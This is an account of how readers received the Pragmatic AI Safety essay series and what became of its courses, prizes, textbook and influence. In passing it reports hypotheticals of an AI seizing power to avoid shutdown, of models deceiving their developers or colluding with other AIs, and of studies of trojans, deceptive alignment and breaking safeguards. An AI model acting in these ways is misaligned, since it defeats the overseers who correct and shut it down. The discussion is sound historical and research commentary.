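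Few of these commenters rejected the idea that people can make AI safe through experiment and gradual improvement. Even Rogers, who wanted far more theory, denied rejecting it. Rogers complained that plenty of people were already doing iterative engineering, and argued that theory would benefit from some of their experience.

A commenter under the fourth post on the EA Forum questioned the series' recommendation of "safety through evolution", asking how anyone could evolve an unaligned AI into a safe one without first releasing it into the real world. The commenter gave the example of an AI running a company. The AI's developers could not simulate everything that might happen to the company, so they might discover only after deployment that the AI would take power from the company's stakeholders to avoid being switched off. The commenter cited *AGI Ruin* and wrote that there would be only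 one try. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case at much greater length that summer, but they were addressing the field as a whole rather than this series.

The same commenter also objected that pursuing "tail impact" conflicts with avoiding capabilities externalities, because less capable systems have less impact. This was a misunderstanding. The term referred to the influence of a piece of research, and a good safety benchmark can influence a whole field without making any model more capable. A better objection concerned Hendrycks and Woodside's statement that a clever and knowledgeable agent need not be honest or kind, which they called well known. The commenter agreed that this was well known about people but asked why it should hold for every possible agent. The post does not explain why, though later results on honesty suggest that it holds for language models at least.

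In the discussion about questionnaires for research papers, Woodside said he had written the series partly to set out its ideas clearly, so that people would have something definite to criticise and would have to be specific. The series received little criticism, but most of it was specific.

### An objection to academic competition

The series' introduction lists habits that safety researchers should adopt from machine learning, including a "highly competitive, pragmatic, no-nonsense culture" and the need for a long record of good research. A LessWrong commenter who had moved from academia to industry liked the post and was glad someone was writing these ideas down, but had doubts about both.

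The commenter thought it was healthy for team members to compete over who contributes most while sharing their work and explaining it clearly, but harmful for researchers to hide their work until they have something unique and impressive, then publish only enough data to prove they did it. Other people then never learn about the details or the dead ends, and may waste months on the same mistakes.

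The commenter objected to relying on long track records partly because the field needed many new people and, in the commenter's view, did not have several decades for them to build reputations. Letting reputation decide was also risky because eminent professors review papers and grant applications. They can keep an outdated approach dominant by rejecting work that departs from it, and may do so until they retire.

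The commenter had found industry "a breath of fresh air" because the whole team wanted the project to succeed, whereas individual professors had wanted their names on papers in prestigious journals. But the company existed to make money, which the commenter felt was not quite right either. The commenter thought the goal should be for everyone to have as much accurate knowledge as possible, as soon as possible, whoever got the credit, and suggested looking for a way to combine the best of industry and academia.

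The history of machine learning partly relieves the commenter's worry. Deep learning took over computer vision without waiting for the established experts to retire, because AlexNet beat their methods on a test that they already accepted. A benchmark lets an unknown researcher show that a method works even if a professor is hostile to it. The worry is therefore most serious where no good benchmark exists and reviewers have to rely on judgment, as they do in much of AI safety. Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that peer review was inconsistent, but they mostly treated its errors as random. If reviewers share a preference for the approach that made them successful, their errors will all favor that approach, and sending a paper to more of them won't help.

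Sharing everything has a downside in AI too, because a competitor might learn how to build a stronger model from an abandoned safety method. A researcher who followed the fourth post's advice would therefore sometimes have to keep such a method private.

### Reading on assignment

In 2022 Hendrycks offered a stream called Interdisciplinary AI Safety at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors. The written exercise was to summarise the third and fourth posts in the series, with bonus points for substantive discussion or disagreement. A second task was to criticise a prominent piece of alignment theory in 250 to 500 words, on the grounds that people develop research taste by evaluating others' arguments.

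Kay, who also raised doubts in this exercise about measuring diffuse factors, thought the third post explained at length how to influence safety culture but never properly argued that it mattered most. Kay summed up the argument, "very loosely", as "because Leveson said so". This slightly undersells Leveson, who has case studies to support her view, but it fairly describes how the post uses her work. Kay was most convinced by the claim that work on reliability trains people to think about rare disasters, and wanted the post to ask what habits other research would teach, such as mechanistic interpretability and the mathematical study of agents.

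Kay, a newcomer, was impressed that Gall's sayings seemed to have predicted mesa-optimisation. Kay also thought the advice to tinker matched experience with GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, since people had learned most of what those models could and couldn't do by using them. But Kay noted that the post hardly explored how tinkering would work on a model that was deceiving its developers. This is probably the most serious objection in Kay's two pages of notes, and it is close to Yudkowsky's.

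Kay summarised the fourth post at length and raised one reservation, that defensive AI systems might collude with offensive ones even if they kept pace with them. Hendrycks and Woodside shared that worry. Kay's second task, a critique of Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper on mesa-optimisation, shows the series' influence, and most of it resembles Hendrycks and Woodside's own views. Kay faulted the paper for offering little experimental evidence, concentrating on reinforcement learning while ignoring language models, and proposing few solutions. Kay also suggested that Hubinger and colleagues could have found the problem through complex-systems theory.

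Another reader posted a summary of the same two essays on the EA Forum, probably for the same exercise. It contains no criticism, but it misreads the third post as saying that plans to align small models first and then scale them up are misleading. Hendrycks and Woodside had said only that such a plan was not airtight, and they recommended starting with simple systems and scaling up carefully. The reader seems to have remembered Gall's warning about scaling up systems but not his advice to start with simple ones.

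Neither set of notes shows what established researchers thought, because the writers were at the start of their careers. They were also writing for a mentor who had co-written the series. They might have softened their criticism to please him, or looked harder for disagreements to earn the bonus points.

### An engineer takes the course

In autumn 2022, an engineer from the oil and gas industry with no experience of machine learning work reviewed Hendrycks's new online course in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The engineer wrote the review for Refine, a programme for new alignment researchers. Woodside, who had helped create parts of the course, read a draft and added replies.

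The reviewer knew AI safety as a field preoccupied with sudden leaps to superintelligence and abstract questions about agency, and was pleasantly surprised to find a course based on real safety engineering. The reviewer especially liked the "Swiss cheese" picture of defence in depth, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and several slices together leave few gaps. But the reviewer fitted the course into the view of alignment that its creators were trying to replace, valuing it mainly as a way to buy time until somebody solved "the hard problem" of alignment. Woodside objected to the phrase, writing that the course's creators saw many hard problems, which people would have to work on iteratively.

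Some of the criticism was professional. The course defined risk roughly as

risk = vulnerability × exposure × hazard,

where the hazard covers both how likely something dangerous is and how severe. The reviewer preferred

risk = probability × severity,

because it separates measures that prevent an accident from measures that limit the damage. In the case of a wet floor, mopping it lowers the probability of a fall, while stronger bones make a fall less severe. The course linked the terms of its own formula to areas of research, with robustness reducing vulnerability, monitoring reducing exposure and alignment reducing the hazard. The reviewer found the links hard to follow. Exposure to a wet floor means walking on it, whereas monitoring tells people that the floor is wet.

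The same problem came up with the "bow tie", a diagram that puts the accident in the middle, prevention on the left and recovery on the right. The course placed monitoring on the right. The reviewer objected that an alarm for wet floors prevents falls but doesn't help someone who has already fallen, and that if the accident is human extinction, the right side is empty. Woodside answered that anomaly detection could identify situations where an AI would be dangerous and so keep people from using it there. But that is also prevention, which supports the reviewer's point. The course's diagram makes more sense if the accident is an AI starting to misbehave, because people might still shut it down before it did irreversible harm.

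The course also explained Leveson's theory of accidents but, as far as the reviewer could tell, never used it. The series likewise explains the theory without using it.

Many of the other complaints were about relevance. The reviewer was not convinced that rotating pictures to improve an image classifier would help align a future AGI. Woodside agreed, but thought such experiments could show what robustness requires in general. The reviewer also could not see what cyberdefence had to do with alignment, and Woodside replied with the series' own point about stolen models.

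Research on trojans was harder to defend. The reviewer listed three conditions that Hubinger and colleagues had said a model must meet to deceive its trainers: its goal must concern what happens after the current round of training, it must understand that training is selecting for some other goal, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. A model with a planted trigger need not meet any of them. Woodside replied that a trigger makes a model do a particular thing in a particular situation, which is perhaps similar to an AI that turns on people when it gets the chance, so methods for detecting one might help with the other. But this reply compares how the models behave, and the reviewer had asked about what causes the behaviour.

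On capabilities, the reviewer doubted that making image classifiers more robust was different from making them better. Woodside said that robust models tend to have worse accuracy, but conceded that anomaly detection was somewhat more correlated with general capabilities. The reviewer also asked whether a detector for proxy gaming would only measure how badly the programmer had specified the goal. Woodside answered this well with the example of a measure that takes a lot of effort, such as asking a large group of people what they think, and an easier substitute, such as a model trained to predict their answers. He said a system that could detect when the two diverged, without asking the people each time, would be very useful.

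The reviewer's biggest disappointment was the chapter on existential risk, which quoted famous people but gave few concrete accounts of how a catastrophe might happen. A commenter agreed, and pointed out that the fifth post of the series explained how each technical problem related to existential risk. The commenter thought the course's creators had kept this material separate on purpose, because some students already worried about existential risk while others were interested only in the technical content. The second group might be put off, or might conclude that they had to accept the arguments about extinction before they could work on the problems. The reviewer would have liked the course to include some of the series, and thought it would be better to drop the chapter than to leave it so thin. Woodside said the chapter was unfinished.

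This division fits the recruiting strategy Hendrycks had described in the Alignment Newsletter, where he warned that research agendas concerned only with AGI would not win enough "market share" in time. The review shows one drawback of that strategy, since the reviewer cared about extinction and already believed in safety engineering, but finished the course unsure how much of it was connected to the risk.

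### Echoes elsewhere

Some readers met the ideas outside the series. In August 2022 Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published an overview of current work in technical alignment. They included an entry on the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks had co-founded, so they evidently considered his work part of the field. Roman Leventov's 2023 essay *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* argued for drawing on several disciplines, much as the third post had. Also in 2023, Steinhardt credited Hendrycks when he wrote about complex systems.

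Woodside, posting as ThomasW, also used the series' arguments in other discussions. When a forum member said that people should be very sceptical of any project whose direct effects were unpromising, and compared AI policy with banning plastic straws, Woodside referred to his earlier writing on diffuse effects. He argued that a quick calculation shows straws to be a tiny part of the pollution problem, but no such calculation exists for policy. His example of a large indirect effect was a billionaire who started a cryptocurrency exchange and came to fund AI safety research as a result. This was presumably Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 and who was later convicted of fraud. The example still shows that indirect effects can be large, but it is no longer a good argument for pursuing them.

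### Why were there so few replies?

The only possible reason on record for the lack of replies is the series' tone, and it comes from someone who did reply. Rogers told the authors that their disdain for theory was transparent, and said it was disheartening that the longest post in a series called Pragmatic AI Safety was about advances in capabilities. The series does sound dismissive in places, and Hendrycks could be sharper elsewhere, as when he wrote in the newsletter about "card-carrying x-risk researchers". This tone may have discouraged some theorists from replying, but it could also have provoked comments, as it did from Rogers.

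The series probably drew less attention than Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* because he was much better known on LessWrong and was telling readers that they were likely to die. The first three posts in the series take about an hour to read, which must have discouraged some people, but *AGI Ruin* was as long as the longest of them, so length explains less of the difference than it might seem to.

The karma scores show no sign that Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* drew readers away from the series. The third and fourth posts appeared before it, on 24 and 30 May, and scored 58 and 51. The fifth came out five days after it and scored 61. Critics of the series also took some of their arguments from Yudkowsky, as the EA Forum commenter's citation shows.

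Prior disagreement probably mattered more. In January 2022, four months before the series began, Steinhardt had written in *More Is Different for AI* that the engineering and philosophy views made "wildly different predictions" about the main risks and what to do about them. Someone sure that a superintelligence would defeat every incremental safeguard had little reason to argue over the details of a benchmark. Woodside accepted this, telling Rogers that people who think engineering can never succeed should work on theory, and that left both sides with little to discuss in comments.

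Readers who agreed with the series could have upvoted it and done little else. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in the introduction that some safety researchers had followed machine learning's methods for years, and these researchers could upvote the posts and continue their work as before. Hendrycks and Woodside also hoped that machine learning specialists who did not read LessWrong would do most of the research, so forum readers who were neither researchers nor funders could do little to carry out the plan even if they approved of it.

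Nobody seems to have surveyed the readers, so which of these explanations is right can only be inferred, and different ones could be true of different readers. Comment counts also leave out arguments that happened elsewhere, such as the one between Hendrycks and Christiano about capabilities externalities.

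## What became of the programme after 2022?

Pragmatic AI Safety drew few replies from forum readers, but its authors could start on the programme without them. They and their colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks directs, created a course, a summer school, competitions, a shared computing cluster and a textbook, and often pointed to the series as background. Alignment research elsewhere also became more experimental in these years, though mostly for other reasons.

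### A course and a summer school

In August 2022 the Center for AI Safety released Introduction to ML Safety, an online course of lectures, readings and programming exercises for people who already knew some machine learning. The announcement linked most of the course's sections to the series. It listed the third post as background for hazard analysis and the fifth as background for robustness, monitoring and alignment. The course's last section followed the series' advice on reducing existential risk. The organisers of a later run, the Intro to ML Safety virtual program, still referred applicants to the fifth post for an explanation of the approach.

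The course and the essays were two versions of the same material. Hendrycks had already spent eight months on the course, so he must have begun it before the first post appeared. He and Woodside also wrote in *Pragmatic AI Safety* that some of their group had been developing the approach in academia for several years. Most introductions to AI safety assumed that readers were unusually open to arguments about extinction, but the course's creators did not expect machine learning researchers to be.

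Woodside spent the summer of 2022 running ML Safety Scholars, in which students, mostly undergraduates, learned deep learning and then took the new course. More than 450 people applied and just over 100 were admitted, as Woodside reported in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*. The stipend was $4,500, and some of the money came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the exchange that collapsed that November. Of the students, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Woodside thought a clearer warning about the workload would have prevented many of the dropouts, because many applicants had assumed that "30-40 hours per week" was an exaggeration.

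Forty-four graduates said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. These figures exclude everyone who quit. Woodside later wished he had included more arguments against AI risk.

Hendrycks and Woodside had written that money alone would not win over leading researchers, but most of the students who graduated said they would not have taken part without the stipend. The stipend also attracted a few people who had no interest in the subject. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism and expelled two who seemed to have enrolled only for the money.

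The Center for AI Safety replaced the summer school with a cheaper virtual course that took 5 to 10 hours a week. About 100 people joined its two cohorts in 2023, according to the Center's review of the year, *AISN #28* (2023).

### Prizes, computing power and a party

The Center also paid people to work on the kinds of problem the series recommended. The announcement of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* referred readers to the second post for background on the machine learning community. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000 for competition prizes at that year's conference, a workshop on adversarial robustness and a fellowship for philosophers. In 2023 more than 125 teams sent over 3,400 entries to a contest on finding Trojans and breaking language models' safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field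 Building* describes another competition, SafeBench, which offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks. SafeBench closely followed the fourth post's advice that inventing a metric is one of the most valuable things a researcher can do.

In February 2023 the Center opened a computing cluster that safety researchers could use for free. By November about 200 people had used it for 63 projects and produced 32 papers. Of the laboratories that answered a survey, 70% said they could not have done their project on the same scale without it, although users of a free service have a reason to praise it. Some of the papers are hard to classify as safety research. One showed that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A", which is at least as much a discovery about general abilities as about safety.

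In 2023 the Center's staff tried to estimate what such programmes achieved. They counted in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their career, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. In the simplest version of the model, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and 58 years of work ahead, and would do nothing relevant to safety without the programme. That student adds

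0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years.

The full model adjusts this for the person's ability, the relevance of their topic, their productivity at each age and the chance that they leave AI. It also gives research done far in the future much less weight than research done now.

| Programme | Cost | Estimated research years gained | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
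| Trojan detection contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

It is hard to believe that a $5,200 party is worth 150 years of research. The party scores so well because it costs only about $15 a guest and attracts professors, each of whom the model counts as ten scientists. The summer school scores badly because its students will not do most of their research for years. The results also depend heavily on tiny assumed effects. For example, the staff assumed that the Trojan contest would raise the average relevance of participants' later research by about 2%, a change too small to detect easily. They called their inputs first guesses and warned that the models might miss diffuse effects, which Hendrycks and Woodside had told readers not to neglect.

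### From forum posts to a textbook

In June 2023 Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which divides the dangers into malicious use, races between developers, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The third post had treated an organisation's habits mainly as conditions that make a technical failure more or less likely. The overview gives organisational risks their own category, because a well-meaning company with no serious rivals could still cause a disaster, for instance by letting a dangerous model leak.

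An updated version of the overview became the first chapter of Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), a textbook for readers with no background in AI. The book's chapters on safety engineering and complex systems take up about 100 of its roughly 490 pages. One section shares its title and much of its content with the third post. The textbook repeats Hendrycks and Woodside's doubt that making AI safe is like making a rocket, a power plant or a computer program safe. It gives five general lessons from complex systems, all of which the third post had drawn from sayings by Gall and Gilb.

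Hendrycks strengthened some of these lessons. To support the warning about scaling up, he added an experiment in which models above a certain size suddenly got much better at raising a proxy reward but did worse at what people wanted. He also qualified his suggestion that AI systems could help oversee other AI systems, adding that this "brings its own risks".

The treatment of accidents improved more. The textbook explains the dispute between Perrow and La Porte, which the third post had left out, without trying to settle it. For example, the many near misses at high-reliability organisations could mean that they were lucky or that their safeguards worked. Hendrycks also restores the idea of deference to expertise, in which staff can make decisions as well as raise alarms, but cautions that a local expert may not know how a decision will affect the rest of the system.

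Another addition divides challenges into puzzles, problems and wicked problems, and Hendrycks counts AI safety as a wicked problem. A puzzle, such as a school timetable, comes with all the information needed to solve it. A problem, such as a broken refrigerator, needs some investigation, but anyone can tell when it is fixed. A wicked problem, such as plastic pollution, has no single cause or final solution, and people learn how good a remedy is mainly by trying it. These examples come from the exercises for *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, the section that shares the third post's title.

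Hendrycks supports this with stories of interventions that backfired. In 2012 Northern Ireland began paying businesses to heat their buildings with wood pellets, but the subsidy was slightly larger than the cost of the fuel, so some people reportedly heated empty buildings for profit. His stories are more recent and better documented than many of Gall's, but like Gall, he picked only failures.

The rule against capabilities externalities remains, in a section of less than three pages. Hendrycks still asks researchers to measure a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities, and still uses RLHF as an example of safety work that improved capabilities. He distinguishes robustness from general capabilities by comparing it to resistance to poison, which does not improve a person's grades.

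The textbook also changes the list of research areas. It adds tests for hazardous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and machine unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Power-averseness and honesty no longer have their own entries, although other parts of the book discuss power-seeking and deception.

Writing for the public led to two larger changes. The book drops almost all of the first pillar, because readers who do not plan to do research have little use for advice on benchmarks and peer review. Competition, which the third post listed but did not analyse, gets the longest chapter, with 84 pages on game theory, conflict and evolution. That chapter at least begins to answer the EA Forum member who asked in 2022 how Pragmatic AI Safety would model races between AI developers.

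In the textbook's reading list for the chapter on complex systems, Hendrycks recommends Gall's *The Systems Bible* but not the forum posts, so a reader might never learn that the series existed. The textbook still gave the material a new audience. Smith (2025) reported in *AI Safety & Society Textbook* that a virtual course using the book had taught more than 500 students.

### Complex systems in other hands

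Outside the Center, Steinhardt is the clearest example of the essays' influence. In *Complex Systems are Hard to Control*, he wrote that his thinking "owes significantly to Dan Hendrycks", cited Hendrycks and Woodside's 2022 work for the lesson that large safe systems evolve from small ones, and thanked Woodside for comments. But Hendrycks had been a doctoral student in Steinhardt's lab, and Steinhardt also credited the 2021 research agenda and a lecture from the course. The essays may have influenced him less than several years of working with Hendrycks.

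Steinhardt thought a variety of AI models would be safer than many copies of one, because models with different goals could restrain each other. But he also took a reason for doubt from Hendrycks's next work in this area, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks argued there that competition would favour AI systems that put their own spread ahead of human goals, so a varied population could have worse goals as a whole than its members had individually.

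In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can fill most of these roles, the state can collect its taxes from AI companies and has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can then use their wealth to influence the laws, which makes it harder for people to regain control. This can happen without any AI deceiving anyone or seizing power. Hendrycks and Woodside had also stressed such feedback loops, but they mostly wanted to prevent accidents, whereas this process could continue even if every AI worked as intended.

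Kulveit and colleagues probably did not get the idea from Pragmatic AI Safety. Kulveit had been writing about alignment as a problem of many interacting agents since 2018. He announced a research group in Prague called Alignment of Complex Systems in early June 2022, within days of the fourth post, which was probably too little time to found a group in response to it. One of his co-authors was Ammann, who published the 2023 dialogue on complex-systems research.

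The research behind *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also predates the series. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation and a large group of colleagues describe three ways groups of AI systems can cause harm. The systems may share a goal but fail to coordinate, have different goals and come into conflict, or cooperate against people's interests, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high. The paper's risk factors include emergent agency, where a group acts as if it had a goal that none of its members has. The foundation grew out of a research agenda that Allan Dafoe and colleagues published in 2020, and it now has its own curriculum. Hendrycks and Woodside included cooperative AI in their 2022 list because it was already a research field, so the series drew on this earlier work.

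Some later work studies populations of AI agents directly. In December 2025 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that AI as capable as a person might first appear as a network of more limited agents that trade skills with one another. If so, testing each agent would not be enough, and people would also need rules for the market where the agents trade. The 2026 study *Human Values Matter* experimented with small simulated communities of agents. Both kinds of group fit the third post's definition of a complex system, but researchers could have come to study them without the series. Google DeepMind had studied groups of learning agents for years, and anyone who connects many agents will soon notice that the group behaves differently from its members.

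Safety engineering also reached the forums through Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. A LessWrong post of the same name applies her control diagrams to AI and raises the concern that regulators will move too slowly for such a fast-changing technology. Someone who starts from Leveson's book can reach many of the series' conclusions without reading the series.

### What made alignment research more empirical?

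By 2026 much of the best-known alignment research consisted of experiments on language models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares had worked on mathematical theories of ideal agents, announced in early 2024 that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. But the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, still did theoretical work on mathematical explanations of what neural networks do.

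Good figures are scarce. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, but these totals don't separate theorists from experimenters. *Building the field of AI safety* notes that safety research, once rare at conferences such as NeurIPS, now appears there regularly. That suggests a shift towards experiments, since most work at these conferences is experimental. Hendrycks had wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, but 600 people would be a very small part of a field with tens of thousands of researchers, even if McAleese missed many academics.

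The arrival of capable language models best explains the change. Before 2022, researchers who worried about deceptive AI had few systems whose deception was worth studying. After ChatGPT they had several, and once companies released models that anyone could download, a student with a modest budget could run the experiments. The availability of these models also explains why the change affected people the series had not persuaded.

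Several causes combined to move Evan Hubinger from theory to experiments. His 2019 paper on mesa-optimisation was almost entirely theoretical, but by 2024 he was at Anthropic, running experiments on language models with hidden triggers. He was investigating much the same worry, but he now had suitable models, a large computing budget and an employer that built such systems.

Hiring by AI companies pushed research in the same direction, because a company that sells language models wants safety work that applies to them. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. Funders also responded to the technology. The US National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme on AI safety, which the Center for AI Safety says it helped initiate and advise. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about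 $40 million for technical safety research, much of it experimental. These causes are difficult to separate, since language models also prompted much of the hiring and funding.

The series came too late to have started the shift. Its introduction described company teams already experimenting on deep networks, and Christiano had worked on RLHF since 2017. Google DeepMind's interpretability team called its 2025 change of direction "pragmatic", and Nanda, who led the team, had given feedback on the series before publication. But the team attributed the change mainly to disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Nearly all the firm evidence of the series' influence involves its authors' own courses and events, their students or Hendrycks's former adviser. The courses and events trained a few hundred people and supported dozens of papers, which probably made the shift a little larger.

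### Where the sociotechnical pillar went

Concern about the institutions around AI also grew after 2022, but mostly outside alignment research. McAleese estimates that the number of people working full-time on non-technical AI safety, such as policy and governance, rose from about 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, growing much faster than the number working on technical safety.

The two authors also moved towards raising existential risk more openly. In the third post they had written that people who raised it too directly with machine learning researchers could lose standing and harm their cause. A year later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2024 the Center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California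 bill on catastrophic risks from large models, which the governor vetoed.

Woodside co-founded the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored a narrower bill, SB 53, that became law in 2025. The law requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The third post had listed regulation and retaliation against whistleblowers among the factors that affect safety. Many other people shaped the law, so it is not simply a product of the series, but Woodside helped change the conditions that the series had described.

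Alignment researchers were much slower to take up the engineering side of this pillar. A few people have applied STPA to AI companies, but benchmarks and experiments on language models are far more common. Even the Center seems to have had trouble fitting safety engineering into shorter courses. Hendrycks now offers an abridged version of the textbook on Coursera. Its modules cover what AI can do, its main risks and its governance, but none is devoted to safety engineering or complex systems. In 2023 the Center brought in a dozen philosophers for a fellowship and 20 legal scholars and policy specialists for a workshop, but its review of the year mentions no similar programme for safety engineers.

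One reason is that researchers need a company's permission to study its safety culture, whereas anyone can download a language model and test it. Carlucci and colleagues had to work from public documents. The first pillar may also have held back the third. Hendrycks and Woodside planned to attract researchers by offering well-defined problems with measurable scores. A student can spend a few months raising a robustness score and publish the result, but there is no agreed way to score whether managers at an AI company listen to bad news.
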